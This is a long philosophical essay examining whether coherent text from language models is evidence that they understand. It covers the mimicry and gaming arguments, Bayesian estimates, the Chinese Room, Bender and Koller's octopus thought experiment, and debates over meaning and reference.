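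Anyone who carries the inference over to models without checking such facts is arguing anthropocentrically, even though the conclusion credits the model with understanding. This objection shows that coherence needs further support before it counts for much, not that models lack understanding. It applies less directly to Hinton's premise that understanding is the only way to predict text really well, because he intends that as a claim about the task, whoever performs it. Still, part of the premise's appeal surely comes from the fact that no person could predict text that well without understanding it.

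### Good at language, good at thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides the ability to use language into two parts. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. For example, English speakers know that "blick" could be a word but "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language in real-world situations. It draws on capacities that are not specific to language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds, and social reasoning.

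They use the distinction to describe two fallacies. The first is to infer that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, so anything that generates long, coherent text must have rich knowledge and be able to reason. People have made this mistake even about ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The second is to infer that whatever is bad at thought must be bad at language. Critics commit it when they notice that a model lacks common sense and conclude that linguists can learn nothing about grammar from it. The two inferences are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other, but people on opposite sides of the debate tend to make them.

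A model can handle the form of an expression without drawing its implications. Mahowald and colleagues describe models that handled the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but, when told that the syntax was better, had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko gave another example in a talk with the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (Fedorenko and Andreas (2022), in *Language Mission*). Her group gave GPT-3 a short passage about GPT-3's command of English grammar and let the model continue it. The model added that it could do this "with no knowledge of syntax, semantics, or even writing". The continuation fits the passage, but taken at face value it means that the model lacks the understanding that coherent sentences supposedly reveal.

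It is less clear whether coherence belongs to formal or functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues mention coherent utterances when they describe formal competence, but they class tracking people and events through a narrative as functional. Staying on one topic for a paragraph may require only formal competence, while writing a detective story whose ending fits its clues requires functional competence, or at least something that does the same job. So "fallacy" seems the right word for inferring thought from *fluency*, but too strong for inferring it from long texts whose reasoning is coherent throughout. Whether that second inference is a good one remains an open question.

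The same paper compares how programs of different generations complete the sentence "The meaning of life is". A program that had learned three-word sequences from *Moby-Dick* produced gibberish. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and the later GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote passages that could pass for a person's. In the April 2024 version, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. That judgment is now dated, since other researchers noted a year later that further training had markedly improved models' reasoning. But the distinction does not depend on it. Even if a model now had both competences, it would still be an open question whether its coherent prose was evidence of functional competence.

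### Evidence from brains

Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction on evidence from the human brain. Functional MRI studies, which track brain activity during tasks, have found a network of regions, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. The network does not respond when they do arithmetic, work through logic problems, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. Strokes can cause global aphasia, the loss of nearly all language, both speech and comprehension. Yet some people with the condition can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations.

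Not everyone accepts such a clean division. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a rival proposal, "neural multifunctionality", according to which language arises from constant interaction between networks specialised for words and sentences and networks that serve thought, emotion and action.

Even if the division is clean, global aphasia doesn't help the critic of language models, who needs a case of language without thought. These patients can think without language. Wernicke's aphasia comes closer. *From thought to language* reports that people with this condition speak fluently, with their syntax largely preserved, but have severe difficulty understanding speech. What they say is often empty of content, and they frequently don't notice. This is good evidence that grammatical speech can occur without comprehension. But their speech also becomes less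 coherent, so it is not an example of *coherence* without understanding, and if anything it suggests that the two decline together in people.

It is also odd to object to generalising from people and then generalise from the layout of their brains. The critic can avoid this by using the brain only to show that the two competences are distinct, which makes it worth asking about each separately in a machine. *Large Language Models* (2023) takes roughly this view, calling the distinction useful whether or not we accept its basis in neuroscience.

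Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether models have a similar division. In five models, they looked for the *circuit* behind each of ten tasks, five formal and five functional. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can still do the task when the researchers disrupt everything else. One formal task is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". If models were organised like the brain, the circuits for formal tasks would share many components with one another and few with the functional circuits.

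The formal circuits shared little with the functional ones, but they also shared little with one another, so there was no single language network. A different measure gave a result closer to the brain's. When Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to perform another task, the formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the functional circuits did better on other functional tasks than on formal ones. Models therefore seem to separate the two competences to some extent, but much less sharply than Mahowald and colleagues describe in people.

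*Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* provides more direct evidence by examining one model at successive stages of training. Between about 5 billion and 13 billion tokens, the acceptability of the model's sentences rose sharply and it began to produce well-formed prose. Its scores on five tests of school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching jump. At that stage, then, the model was writing decent sentences without the abilities a reader would normally infer from them. This supports the critics on well-formed prose, though nobody would expect a model at that stage to keep up a long argument.

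### The gaming problem

A system that learns from human writing also learns what people find convincing. In an essay in YFile (2023), a news site of York University in Canada, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the resulting difficulty the *gaming problem*. They discuss sentience, the capacity to feel, but not understanding.

Scientists who study animal sentience look for markers of it, such as nursing a wound or giving up something valued to escape a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. No single marker is decisive, but a long and varied list can make sentience the best explanation. Andrews and Birch argue that this method fails for language models. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation in which the company's model LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. From a person, this would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training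 data contained a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so the model could have produced the same words whether or not it felt anything.

Gaming in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive. Andrews and Birch give the example of a robotic patient, built at Imperial College London to help train doctors, which makes pained facial expressions. It only has to register pressure and convert it into an expression modelled on a typical human one. In an interview (IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*), Birch said researchers have to worry that a language model knows everything about what humans find persuasive, a worry they don't have with a mouse. He also points out in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* that even a full set of markers could mean either that the system is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade people that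 it is.

Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker loses its evidential value once a system can game it, but their examples support only a weaker conclusion. A marker has no value only if a system without sentience is as likely to display it as a system with sentience. If gaming makes the two probabilities closer but not equal, the marker is still weak evidence. The objection to the argument from coherence requires only this weaker conclusion.

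Much of the gaming problem carries over from sentience to understanding. Training data are full of good explanations and of phrases such as "I see what you mean". Such phrases are no evidence of understanding when a model produces them, and a standard account of photosynthesis is only slightly better evidence. But while the robotic patient can grimace convincingly for years without coming any closer to pain, a system cannot keep giving correct answers to new questions about photosynthesis unless it has some way of working them out. On an ability-based account, being able to work them out is at least part of understanding photosynthesis. The gaming problem is therefore less damaging to coherence as evidence of understanding than as evidence of sentience, and least damaging when the questions are new.

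### The mimicry argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) explain why imitation undermines this sort of inference. Their standard example is the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the toxic monarch. Predators treat the monarch's wing pattern as a sign of toxicity and leave monarchs alone. The viceroy has a similar pattern because predators react to the resemblance, not because it is toxic. A biologist who knows this cannot infer from its wings that a viceroy is toxic, although it might be. A toy that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on works the same way. In people the word normally indicates an intention to greet, but the toy makes the sound because of how children react to it.

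Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of California and it answers "Sacramento". When people write this (S1), it reliably indicates that they know the capital (F). Schwitzgebel and Pober say the model gives its answer (S2) because it matches human text and because users will read it. Pretraining rewards only the match. They conclude that we can't infer from the answer that the model knows the capital without a further argument, which must show either directly that the model has this knowledge or that producing the answer requires it.

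Their conclusion is about consciousness, but the Sacramento example is about knowledge, and the argument has the same form for any property F that people normally infer from text, including understanding. They doubt that any further argument for machine consciousness could win general agreement, because the science of consciousness is so unsettled. That doubt applies less readily to understanding, because on at least some accounts of it, researchers can test what a model does with unfamiliar problems and examine how it does it.

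If aliens arrived in a spaceship and talked with people, Schwitzgebel and Pober would credit them with consciousness by default, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few sophisticated creatures that had it. They deny this presumption to machines that mimic people because of how those machines came about, not out of prejudice in favour of biology. They treat history only as evidence, whereas Chen and colleagues' causal-history requirement makes the right history part of what understanding is.

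Schwitzgebel and Pober support their description of pretrained models as mimics by pointing out that a model's answers would change if human texts changed and the world stayed the same. But the same is true of a pupil who learned the capital of California from a book. She would have said Los Angeles if every book had, and yet she does know the capital. The better argument is that pretraining rewards a match to the text whether the text is true or false, while the pupil reads to find out about California, and her teachers would correct a false answer even if it matched some book.

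That point holds best for a model that has only been pretrained. Later training can reward correct answers and successful actions, and Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that models trained this way are no longer pure mimics. They still think that patterns from pretraining are the main reason models write as they do. They also say that the mimicry argument would no longer apply to a model trained primarily by engaging with the world. Since training can combine these methods in any proportion, the strength of the argument should vary between models.

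*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues for the opposite conclusion, again about consciousness. It imagines a machine that nobody can tell apart from a person, even in a rich face-to-face exchange. People judge others to be conscious from their behaviour and from interacting with them, so consistency requires the same judgement about the machine. Anyone who suspends judgement about the machine should suspend it about people too. Treating the two differently would mean relying on something outside the interaction, which the paper identifies with metaphysical commitments.

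But a system's training history is outside the interaction and is not metaphysics. An examiner who receives two identical papers, and then learns that one candidate saw the answers beforehand, draws different conclusions about what the two candidates know. This is consistent and doesn't rely on a theory of the mind. Matching behaviour would settle the matter only if behaviour were the only evidence available, and there is plenty of other evidence for both people and language models.

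### The objection in numbers

All these arguments concern one quantity in the likelihood ratio, the probability that a system *without* understanding would write equally coherent text. The following numbers are invented to show how much depends on it. Suppose that somebody begins with a credence of 0.2 that a system understands a subject, and that a system which does understand it would write coherently about it with probability 0.95. If a system without understanding would do so with probability 0.01, the credence after reading a coherent text is

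(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.19 / 0.198 ≈ 0.96

If the probability is 0.7 instead, the credence is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25

The first figure might suit a human stranger, and a critic might choose something like the second for a language model. Both calculations use the same text, reader and starting credence.

An incoherent text would also have changed the reader's mind. On the figures above, a system with understanding writes incoherently with probability 0.05. The table shows how coherent and incoherent text would each affect the reader's view, for four values of the disputed probability.

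| Probability of coherence without understanding | Coherent text favours understanding by | Credence after coherent text | Incoherent text counts against understanding by | Credence after incoherent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95 to 1 | 0.96 | 19.8 to 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 to 1 | 0.70 | 18 to 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.44 | 14 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.25 | 6 to 1 | 0.04 |

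In the last row, coherence is hardly evidence of understanding, but incoherence is quite strong evidence against it. Similarly, a six-year-old who can recite the alphabet may or may not be able to read, but one who can't recite it probably can't read.

The asymmetry is not peculiar to these numbers. Let *p* be the probability of coherence with understanding and *q* the probability without it, with *p* greater than *q*. Incoherence is the stronger evidence when

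(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*) > *p* / *q*

which is the same as *q*(1 − *q*) > *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, this holds whenever *q* is above 0.05. So unless coherence without understanding is rare, a lapse tells the reader more than a success does. The effect does depend on *p* being high. If systems that understand often ramble for unrelated reasons, so that *p* is only 0.8, then with *q* = 0.7 incoherence counts against understanding by just 1.5 to 1.

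This may explain why better models have not ended the argument. In the 2022 talk, Andreas could still say that models were good at fluent text but less good at text that was true or even globally coherent. Such lapses were good evidence against understanding. Critics lost this evidence as later models made fewer of them, but a critic who puts *q* at 0.7 still has no reason to conclude that the models understand.

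A model's coherent answers are not independent pieces of evidence for understanding. If a model can write coherently about volcanoes without understanding them, it can probably do the same for glaciers, so the tenth answer adds much less than the first. With *q* = 0.7, ten independent answers would favour understanding by about 21 to 1 and raise the credence from 0.2 to 0.84, but ten answers of the same sort would raise it by less. A few answers that would be difficult to produce by the method the critic has in mind are stronger evidence than many of the same sort.

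### When imitation takes understanding

The main reply is that imitation and understanding are compatible. Training rewards the text a model produces, so it favours whatever internal process produces that text, and that process may be understanding. Saying that a model imitates human writing describes what developers trained it to do but leaves open how it does it.

Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this possibility. "Mimicry needn't always be mere mimicry," they write, and they imagine a butterfly whose easiest way to grow the monarch's wing pattern is to produce a toxin. They also consider Block's conversation machine, which stores an enormous number of prepared replies, and say that nothing like it could ever evolve. The obvious way to behave over a long period as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They say that sufficiently demanding mimicry might in practice require memory, self-representation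 and linguistic understanding.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) similarly raises the possibility that, in AI agents that play human-like roles, the mechanisms behind the mimicry could turn out to be functionally equivalent to the neural mechanisms behind the human behaviour. The paper connects the issue to an old philosophical example, the perfect actor, who behaves exactly like someone in pain but feels none. The example is much more convincing for pain than for understanding. An actor who plays a chess grandmaster and has to beat real opponents on stage every night needs to be able to play chess, even though he is only acting, unless somebody is passing him the moves.

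How well this reply works depends on how demanding the audience is. A mimic only has to be good enough for its receiver, and Schwitzgebel and Pober observe that people are often easy to fool or delight. Only a god-like receiver could detect every difference and leave the mimic no option but to acquire F. Language models face several audiences in training. Pretraining scores every token, but missing the few tokens that depend on a long plot adds very little to a model's average loss. A human rater who reads an answer once may reward a plausible mistake. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematical problem ignores the prose around it, but may miss a bad step that still leads to the right result. Training is therefore more likely to have selected for understanding in subjects where mistakes are easy to catch and heavily penalised than in subjects where sounding right is enough.

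The reply rebuts the claim that imitation excludes understanding, but it doesn't establish that understanding is present. "May be understanding" is compatible with a probability of 0.01 or 0.7. Schwitzgebel and Pober asked for an argument that the text requires F, which here is understanding, and Hinton's premise, if true, would be such an argument. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely a system without understanding is to produce open-ended coherence. This is coherence across topics and follow-up questions that are not fixed in advance, so the system cannot rely on a few prepared performances.

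This probability is hard to estimate from past cases. Everyone agrees that ELIZA and the *Moby-Dick* program understood nothing, but neither could stay coherent on open-ended topics, and whether the systems that can do so understand is in dispute. A defender can say that for decades no program without understanding came close, which suggests a low probability. A critic can answer that none of those programs had trained on trillions of words, so their failures reveal little about a program that has. The critic is right, but she still has no uncontroversial example of a system that is coherent without understanding. She does better to look for coherent answers that hide a misunderstanding, which experimenters can do with follow-up questions that test the answer.

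The probability of such coherence without understanding also depends on what "understanding" means. Someone who equates understanding with the ability to answer well across open-ended conversation will put it near zero, almost by definition. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience may put it very high, and better answers from the model need not change that estimate. On a model-based account, the probability depends on which internal processes can produce such text and how many of them amount to understanding. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model does and how it does it, and still choose probabilities as different as 0.01 and 0.7.

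## The case that crediting understanding is an anthropomorphic error

The mimicry argument leaves open whether language models understand. Other critics think the answer is no, at least for programs that only ever deal with text, because such a program has no access to what words mean. On their view, people who credit it with understanding are attributing to the machine something they did themselves when they read its output. Someone who accepts this starts with a prior at or near zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise a prior of zero.

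### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room while people outside pass him notes in Chinese. He can't read Chinese and doesn't know that the notes contain questions, but he has rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back, based only on the symbols' shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think he knows Chinese. Searle argued that a computer likewise follows rules for symbols without knowing what they stand for, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

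The most common answer to Searle, the *systems reply*, is that the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. He is only one part of the system and does roughly the job of a computer's processor. Similarly, a person understands English although none of her neurons does.

Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But a defender of the systems reply can say that the memorised program is a second system running in Searle's head. If somebody asked in Chinese where he was born, the program's answer might be Shanghai, whereas Searle's own answer in English would be Denver. Searle found such replies implausible, but the thought experiment doesn't rule them out.

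The example is also misleading because a program that can hold a good conversation is nothing like a rule book that a man could leaf through. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one per second without sleep would need over 6,000 years per token. People are confident that nothing in the room understands because they imagine something small and simple, and nobody has experience of a system this large being worked by hand. The slowness itself is no reason to think that the system understands.

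Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models refute Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle wrote that the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that rules govern how they combine but nothing connects them to what they are about. Wright thinks this was arguably true of the programs of 1980. But a language model places each word in a space with thousands of dimensions. He illustrates this with two dimensions, lethality and speed, putting a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and a word's position works like a list of the properties of the thing it stands for, which is unlike anything in the rules of Searle's room.

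Searle could answer that he could do the arithmetic by hand and still have no idea that (10, 10) had anything to do with tigers. So Wright hasn't refuted the argument, but he has improved the systems reply. Its defenders can now point to a particular structure in the room and explain what it does, instead of saying vaguely that the whole room understands.

Whether such a structure is enough depends on what understanding is. On his model-based account, Wright would credit understanding to a system that processes information in ways functionally comparable to those the brain uses when people understand something. He deliberately leaves out conscious experience, and observes that Searle's 1980 paper doesn't mention it either. In 2010, though, Searle said the paper had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (the philosophers' word for being about something).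 If understanding requires consciousness, a map of word meanings doesn't establish understanding, and Wright accepts that the question may then never have an answer.

### The octopus on the cable

Searle's argument applies to every program, however it came about. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower one in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), about what a program can learn from text alone. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

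They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. *Meaning* is a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

Meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that somebody can use *e* to convey. Understanding an utterance means getting from *e* to *i*.

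To interpret an expression, a listener uses its *standing meaning*, which is what it conventionally means whoever says it. Bender (2026) gives an example in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture at the University of Washington. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other says yes. The first says, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the second answers, "I didn't say that." Both know the standing meaning of "yes", but they disagree about what it committed the second speaker to.

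A collection of text contains expressions but not the intents behind them. Bender says in the lecture that for language models "their only input is form". She and Koller conclude that no learner, however clever, could work out from this input which expressions go with which intents.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies very well. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can't build one, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that sort of thing. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn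 them into a weapon. The octopus has never encountered this situation in the messages and can't connect "bear" or "sticks" with anything, so it can't give useful advice.

The bear is the weakest part of the story. The octopus fails partly because two islanders rarely discuss bears. A language model trains on many texts about bears, sticks, spears and fire, and present-day chatbots can give sensible advice in answer to A's question. Bender and Koller could reply that the people who wrote those texts had already connected the words to the things, so the model is only relying on connections they made. But this reply no longer treats the example as a test of behaviour. If a good answer would have been a sign of understanding, the story made a prediction about behaviour that has held up badly. Otherwise, the bear adds nothing to the argument, which rests on the definition of meaning.

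Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, dispute the inference that a program without direct contact with the world must lack knowledge of it. They follow the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that what someone already knows can be evidence for further knowledge, just as sensory experience can. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, for instance, but historians know a lot about him from documents. Gomes and Shyam argue that because people have put so much knowledge into writing, a program could acquire some of it from text.

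This is a good answer to the claim that knowledge always needs direct contact. But a historian who reads about Caesar already speaks a language that is connected to the world, and the octopus doesn't. The harder question is how a learner gets its first words. In slides for a medical audience, Bender pointed out that babies can't learn a language from television or radio alone, and that interaction is the key. A program that reads trillions of words, though, might manage without something that babies need.

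### Readers who supply the speaker

A found the octopus's early replies meaningful because she could make sense of them, not because the octopus meant anything. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues apply this idea to people who read machine text. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that readers supply the coherence themselves, by inferring who wrote a text, what the writer believes and what the writer wants to convey, whether or not there was a writer.

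In an interview with El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender explained why it is so hard to resist crediting language models with understanding. People who know a language well stop noticing its form and seem to experience the meaning directly, and they infer the author's intentions by reflex. She told El Español, in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that companies have deliberately strengthened the illusion by designing chatbots that say "I" and display the moving dots that in a messaging app mean somebody is typing.

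Readers do imagine a speaker behind the text, and experimenters have measured how readily they do it. But readers can't be supplying all of the coherence, because people who easily follow GPT-4's paragraphs can't make sense of the *Moby-Dick* program's gibberish. They bring the same habits to both, so the difference must lie in the texts. The slogan works better as a claim about intent. Readers add the idea that somebody meant the text, but its pronouns already refer properly and its conclusions already follow. Something in the model's processing produced those features, and we can't tell what it was from the fact that readers wrongly imagine a speaker.

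Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, trace part of the problem to vocabulary. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to establish. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" instead and see if he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. This is excellent advice, but a researcher who follows it might still make a convincing case. Bender and Inie go further and say that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. On a purely ability-based account, it does, so anyone who extends their claim to understanding needs an argument against such accounts as well as a warning about vocabulary.

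Bender's claim about parrots covers only language models, so it is narrower in one way than its popular use suggests. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complains that "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, including language models and programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or match photographs of the same person. In her lecture, she presents both the octopus paper and the parrots paper as being about language models. A program that predicts protein shapes well is therefore not a counterexample to her claim.

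She also applies the claim to models that have had further training after pretraining. She told El Español that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible responses, but she still said that the mind users imagine behind a chatbot's text doesn't exist. The argument from form needs additional support to cover these models, because it relied on form being the only input.

### "It only predicts the next token"

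Critics often reduce the parrot argument to the claim that a language model only predicts the next token. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie's version, which is that models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how probably they occur together, and therefore lack the basic capacity for semantics. Keller and Eisenmann think this confuses the training objective with what a system learns while pursuing it. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. A program trained to predict text can likewise learn anything that helps it predict.

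Gomes and Shyam describe more exactly what the task involves, using an operation on formal languages called the derivative. The derivative of a set of sentences with respect to a word is the set of everything that can follow that word at the start of a sentence. Take a tiny language with three sentences, "bats fly", "bats sleep" and "boots leak". Its derivative with respect to "bats" is

{fly, sleep}

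The derivative of this set with respect to "fly" contains only the empty string, so "bats fly" is a complete sentence of the language. The derivative with respect to "leak" contains no strings at all, so "bats leak" is not a sentence. A program that learns which words can come next is therefore learning, roughly, which strings belong to the language.

For English, that depends on grammar, subject matter and much else, so the word "only" is misleading. But the tiny language excludes "bats leak" because nobody wrote it, not because of anything about bats, and written English includes common falsehoods as well as truths. Gomes and Shyam also acknowledge that success at prediction doesn't reliably indicate how well a model will do on reasoning tests. Like Keller and Eisenmann, they have a good reply to the claim that prediction *can't* lead to understanding. Whether it has done so in a particular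 model depends on what the model learned, such as whether it has a world model, and nobody can determine that from the training objective.

### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that chatbots are fluent and useful but argue that their outputs have no literal meaning at all. Their argument has two premises:

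1. An utterance has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have these intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there. Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention helped to decide what "bat" meant, even though nobody recognised that intention.

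Pronouns raise the same issue. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman may be wearing the glasses and either may own them, which gives four readings. If Sita has poor eyesight, readers can easily take the sentence to be about her own glasses, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that only the speaker's intention selects a reading. On their view, when a program without intentions prints the sentence, there is no fact about which woman "she" refers to or whose glasses she is wearing.

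On this view, the meaning of every sentence depends on the speaker's intention, not just the meaning of ambiguous ones. Any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker always has to intend one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. It is implicit when a particular concept in the speaker explains what she says. If Sita's concept of the animal led her to say "bat", she meant the animal.

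This makes the first premise more plausible, because few people consciously decide which conventions to follow. But it also means that researchers could look for an intention inside a model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they would not find one. Tokenizers split text without regard to the boundaries between meaningful units. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing about the network marks its input as language. Training rewards only predicting tokens. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

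The claim about the single vector is true only of the first step of processing, before attention mixes in the context. A model that writes "bat" in a passage about caves is therefore in a different internal state from one that writes it in a passage about cricket, and the difference affects what it writes next. By their own standard, such a state is at least a candidate for an implicit intention. It might track only which words go together, but they would need evidence about the state itself to show that.

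A better reason to think it an error is that a model picks tokens partly at random, so two runs may give answers that contradict each other. This suggests that no single belief lies behind them. By contrast, suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and she tells them to take the F train. She could have worded her answer in many ways, but all of them would have expressed the same belief. People can measure how often a model contradicts itself, however. If it recommended the F train in 99 runs out of 100, varying only the wording, its answers would look much more like Sita's.

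Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why meaningless outputs seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail that happens to look like the sentence about the bat. A person who finds the trail can't help reading it. She pretends, in effect, that a competent speaker wrote it, and gives it what they call *ersatz meaning*. They think this pretence is often worthwhile with chatbots. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animals because that makes the answer relevant and true.

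But the ant's trail is a coincidence, so nobody would rely on the ant to answer another question. Pretence explains how readers get a proposition from a string of text, but not why the propositions they get from chatbots this way are so often true. Part of the explanation must lie in the training text and what the model took from it, possibly including some understanding.

### Borrowing a name

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer to things through the community that uses them. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt it, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false, but her statement is still about Peano because she picked up the name from people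 who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Bender and Koller misdescribe the training data, because a model's inputs are forms "with particular histories of meaningful use" rather than bare forms.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor, although the name has the same history. To borrow a name, a person has to intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection, and they think any such intention would be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they know of none that models can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that such a general intention wouldn't determine which kind of bat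 a speaker meant.

In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever dropped the intention altogether. On their view, a system's word can denote the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the dominant source in the training text were a famous boxer, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory that assigns one source to each name. It is less serious if context changes the model's internal state, as it does for "bat", because the source might then differ between conversations.

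Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a speaker can refer to something while understanding almost nothing about it, as Lucy does with Peano. Their reply removes one reason for denying that models understand, the claim that their words aren't about anything, but it provides no evidence that models do understand. Understanding also doesn't require referring to anything, since a person who reads silently may understand every word without intending to communicate.

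### What text alone leaves open

Bender and Koller are right that patterns among forms can reveal a structure without revealing which things in the world have it. Suppose a learner sees only the true sentences "A R B" and "B R C". It also knows that A, B and C stand for a mouse, a dog and a horse in some order, and that R means either "is smaller than" or "is larger than". The sentences eliminate all but two of the 3! × 2 = 12 possible interpretations. Either A is the mouse and R means "is smaller than", or A is the horse and R means "is larger than". Further sentences about the animals' sizes would not rule out either one. A real learner would have even less to go on, because it would not start with a list of possible meanings.

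Still, the patterns in the same example rule out ten of the twelve interpretations, and B is the dog in both that remain. One labelled picture of a mouse would show which of them is correct.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings, and claim that a model trained on it would learn exactly the same weights. That would be true only if English* speakers also wrote the same texts, but what people write depends partly on what the world is like. If "bear" meant *spoon*, people would write about keeping bears in a kitchen drawer. The weights would stay the same only if the new meanings preserved every such pattern, which limits the choice of meanings far more than "wildly different" suggests.

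Many current models learn from more than text. Multimodal models process images and sound, and other models run the code they write and receive the result. Bender and Koller accepted that a program could conceivably learn meaning from data that represent something beyond form. Their argument concerns programs without such data, such as one that learns from Java code without ever encountering its output, and so can't be expected to predict what a piece of code will do. As it stands, the argument doesn't cover models that learn from more than text, and a critic would have to show that the extra data are too limited to teach them meaning.

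Human feedback may connect a language model's words to things. Gomes and Shyam cite the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière as arguing that it overcomes this problem, known as grounding. But raters can reward answers that merely sound right. Feedback from a program's output is better because it doesn't depend on what anybody likes.

Wright relies most on images. He argues that a chatbot has connected a word to a thing if it can recognise an apple through a phone's camera, call it a fruit and suggest desserts. Searle had already rejected this kind of reply in 1980, arguing that signals from a camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols. However, signals from the eye reach the brain as electrical impulses, which are no more like apples than numbers are. Searle believed that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he didn't identify them in the Chinese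 Room argument.

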